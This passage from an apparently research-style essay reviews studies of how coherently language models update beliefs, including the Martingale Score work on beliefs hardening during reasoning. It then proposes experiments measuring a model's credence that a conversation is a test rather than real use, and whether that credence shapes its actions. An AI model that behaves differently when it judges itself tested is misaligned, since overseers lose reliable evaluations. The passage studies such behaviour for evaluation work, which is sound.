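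Less coherent answers also tended to be less accurate. Within each model, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.62 with the error in the direct answer. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Still, a user can use the gap to identify unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones.

Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller gaps, either across models or when one model answered rewordings of the same question. All of Potash's models reasoned before answering, so this result doesn't show whether reasoning is better than none. *From Prompts to Posteriors* makes that comparison, and reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule without reasoning and improve drastically with it. Its tests include an artificial world of invented proteins, where the researchers know the correct posterior. Modern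 reasoning models calculated such posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Reasoning may therefore help a great deal even if longer reasoning doesn't help further.

### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

Reasoning can also introduce its own bias. In *Martingale Score*, Zhonghao He, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues tested whether models argue themselves further into the view they start with. A judge model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and estimated how strongly it expressed belief in a claim. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes in belief:

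$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

If $M$ is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. With $M = 0.1$, for example, the average change per step is 0.04 higher for a belief of 0.9 than for a belief of 0.5.

The study tested six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, controversial opinions and decisions about accepting scientific papers. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasts, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

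The judge's estimates agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people. Random errors in the estimates can't easily explain the result, because a starting estimate that is too high by chance will tend to be followed by a lower one, which makes $M$ negative. But a systematic error could explain it. If a model writes cautiously at first and firmly at the end, the judge's estimates may rise when only the style has changed.

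It is also unclear how far a positive score shows incoherence, since an outsider can sometimes predict a coherent agent's updates. Suppose a model is underconfident, so that claims it gives a probability of 0.7 are true 90% of the time. If it then works out the answers, its credence in such claims will usually rise, and $M$ will tend to be positive even if the model conditions perfectly. For forecasting questions, the score's link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation, but the same check isn't possible for opinions, which have no correct answers.

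*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same score to reasoning models searching for good biochemical candidates and reported no entrenchment. The models overreacted to their first data, which moved their beliefs the most, but their later updates were better calibrated. The two studies' results may differ because models in the biochemical tasks received new measurements, while He and colleagues studied how models respond to their own arguments.

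The biochemical study also compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. If we measure movement by the squared change in a credence $p$, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, a Bayesian's movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. The urn passes this test too. Its first draw changes the credence by 1/6, a squared change of 1/36, and lowers the uncertainty from 1/4 to 2/9, a fall of 1/36. So a model can pass both tests while learning from tosses it made up.

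### What a direct test would measure

Almost all of these tests cover coins, news, exam questions or science, rather than which copy the model is or whether someone is testing it. Some include the model's own words in its input, but they still measure its beliefs about something outside itself.

To test how a model treats its own outputs, an experimenter could describe a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. In some conversations, the experimenter would report a real toss that landed heads. In others, the model would write an imaginary toss, and the experimenter would keep only the conversations where it wrote "heads". The model would then state its credence that the next real toss will land heads. The right answers are 2/3 after the real toss and 1/2 after the imaginary one. A model that behaved like the urn would give 2/3 in both cases, and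 one that ignored all evidence would give 1/2 in both. The important measurement is the difference between the two answers, which a martingale test doesn't include.

A test of self-location could copy the Sleeping Beauty experiment. The experimenter tosses a coin and runs the same prompt once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory between runs. If the coin landed heads, this must be the first run, so a coherent model satisfies

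$$c(\text{heads}) = c(\text{heads} \mid \text{first run}) \times c(\text{first run})$$

Elga's credences pass, since $1/2 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, and so do Lewis's, since $2/3 \times 3/4 = 1/2$. A model that answered 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4 would fail, because the last two numbers multiply to 3/8 rather than 1/2. The experimenter could then tell the model that this is the first run and check whether it moves to the conditional credence it had stated. A double halfer would reject that last step, but otherwise the test doesn't require settling the puzzle.

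An experimenter could apply Imran and colleagues' equation to whether a conversation is a test, with "test" and "real use" as the hypotheses. The experimenter would need to measure the slope as well as the correlation, and use several wordings to separate noise from persistent incoherence. If the experimenter also controlled how often each kind of conversation occurred, they could check whether the model was calibrated.

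Measuring the credence is harder. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes asking the model whether a proposition is true, then dividing the probability that it agrees by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If a model agrees with probability 0.02, disagrees with probability 0.08 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.2. But asking a model whether it is being tested gives it evidence that it is. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to models' internal beliefs as well as their stated ones, which suggests a way to measure the credence without asking the model. The experimenter would first have to show that the internal signal tracks a credence and not just the style of the prompt.

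A model's stated credences may also be poor evidence of the credences that guide its actions. A model can use Bayes' theorem to calculate 16.8% from a prior and two likelihoods, as Potash's models did with fully specified problems, and then act as if the conversation were certainly real. A direct test would therefore also need to include a choice whose best option depends on the credence, such as whether to run a quick check before deleting a file that might belong to a real user.
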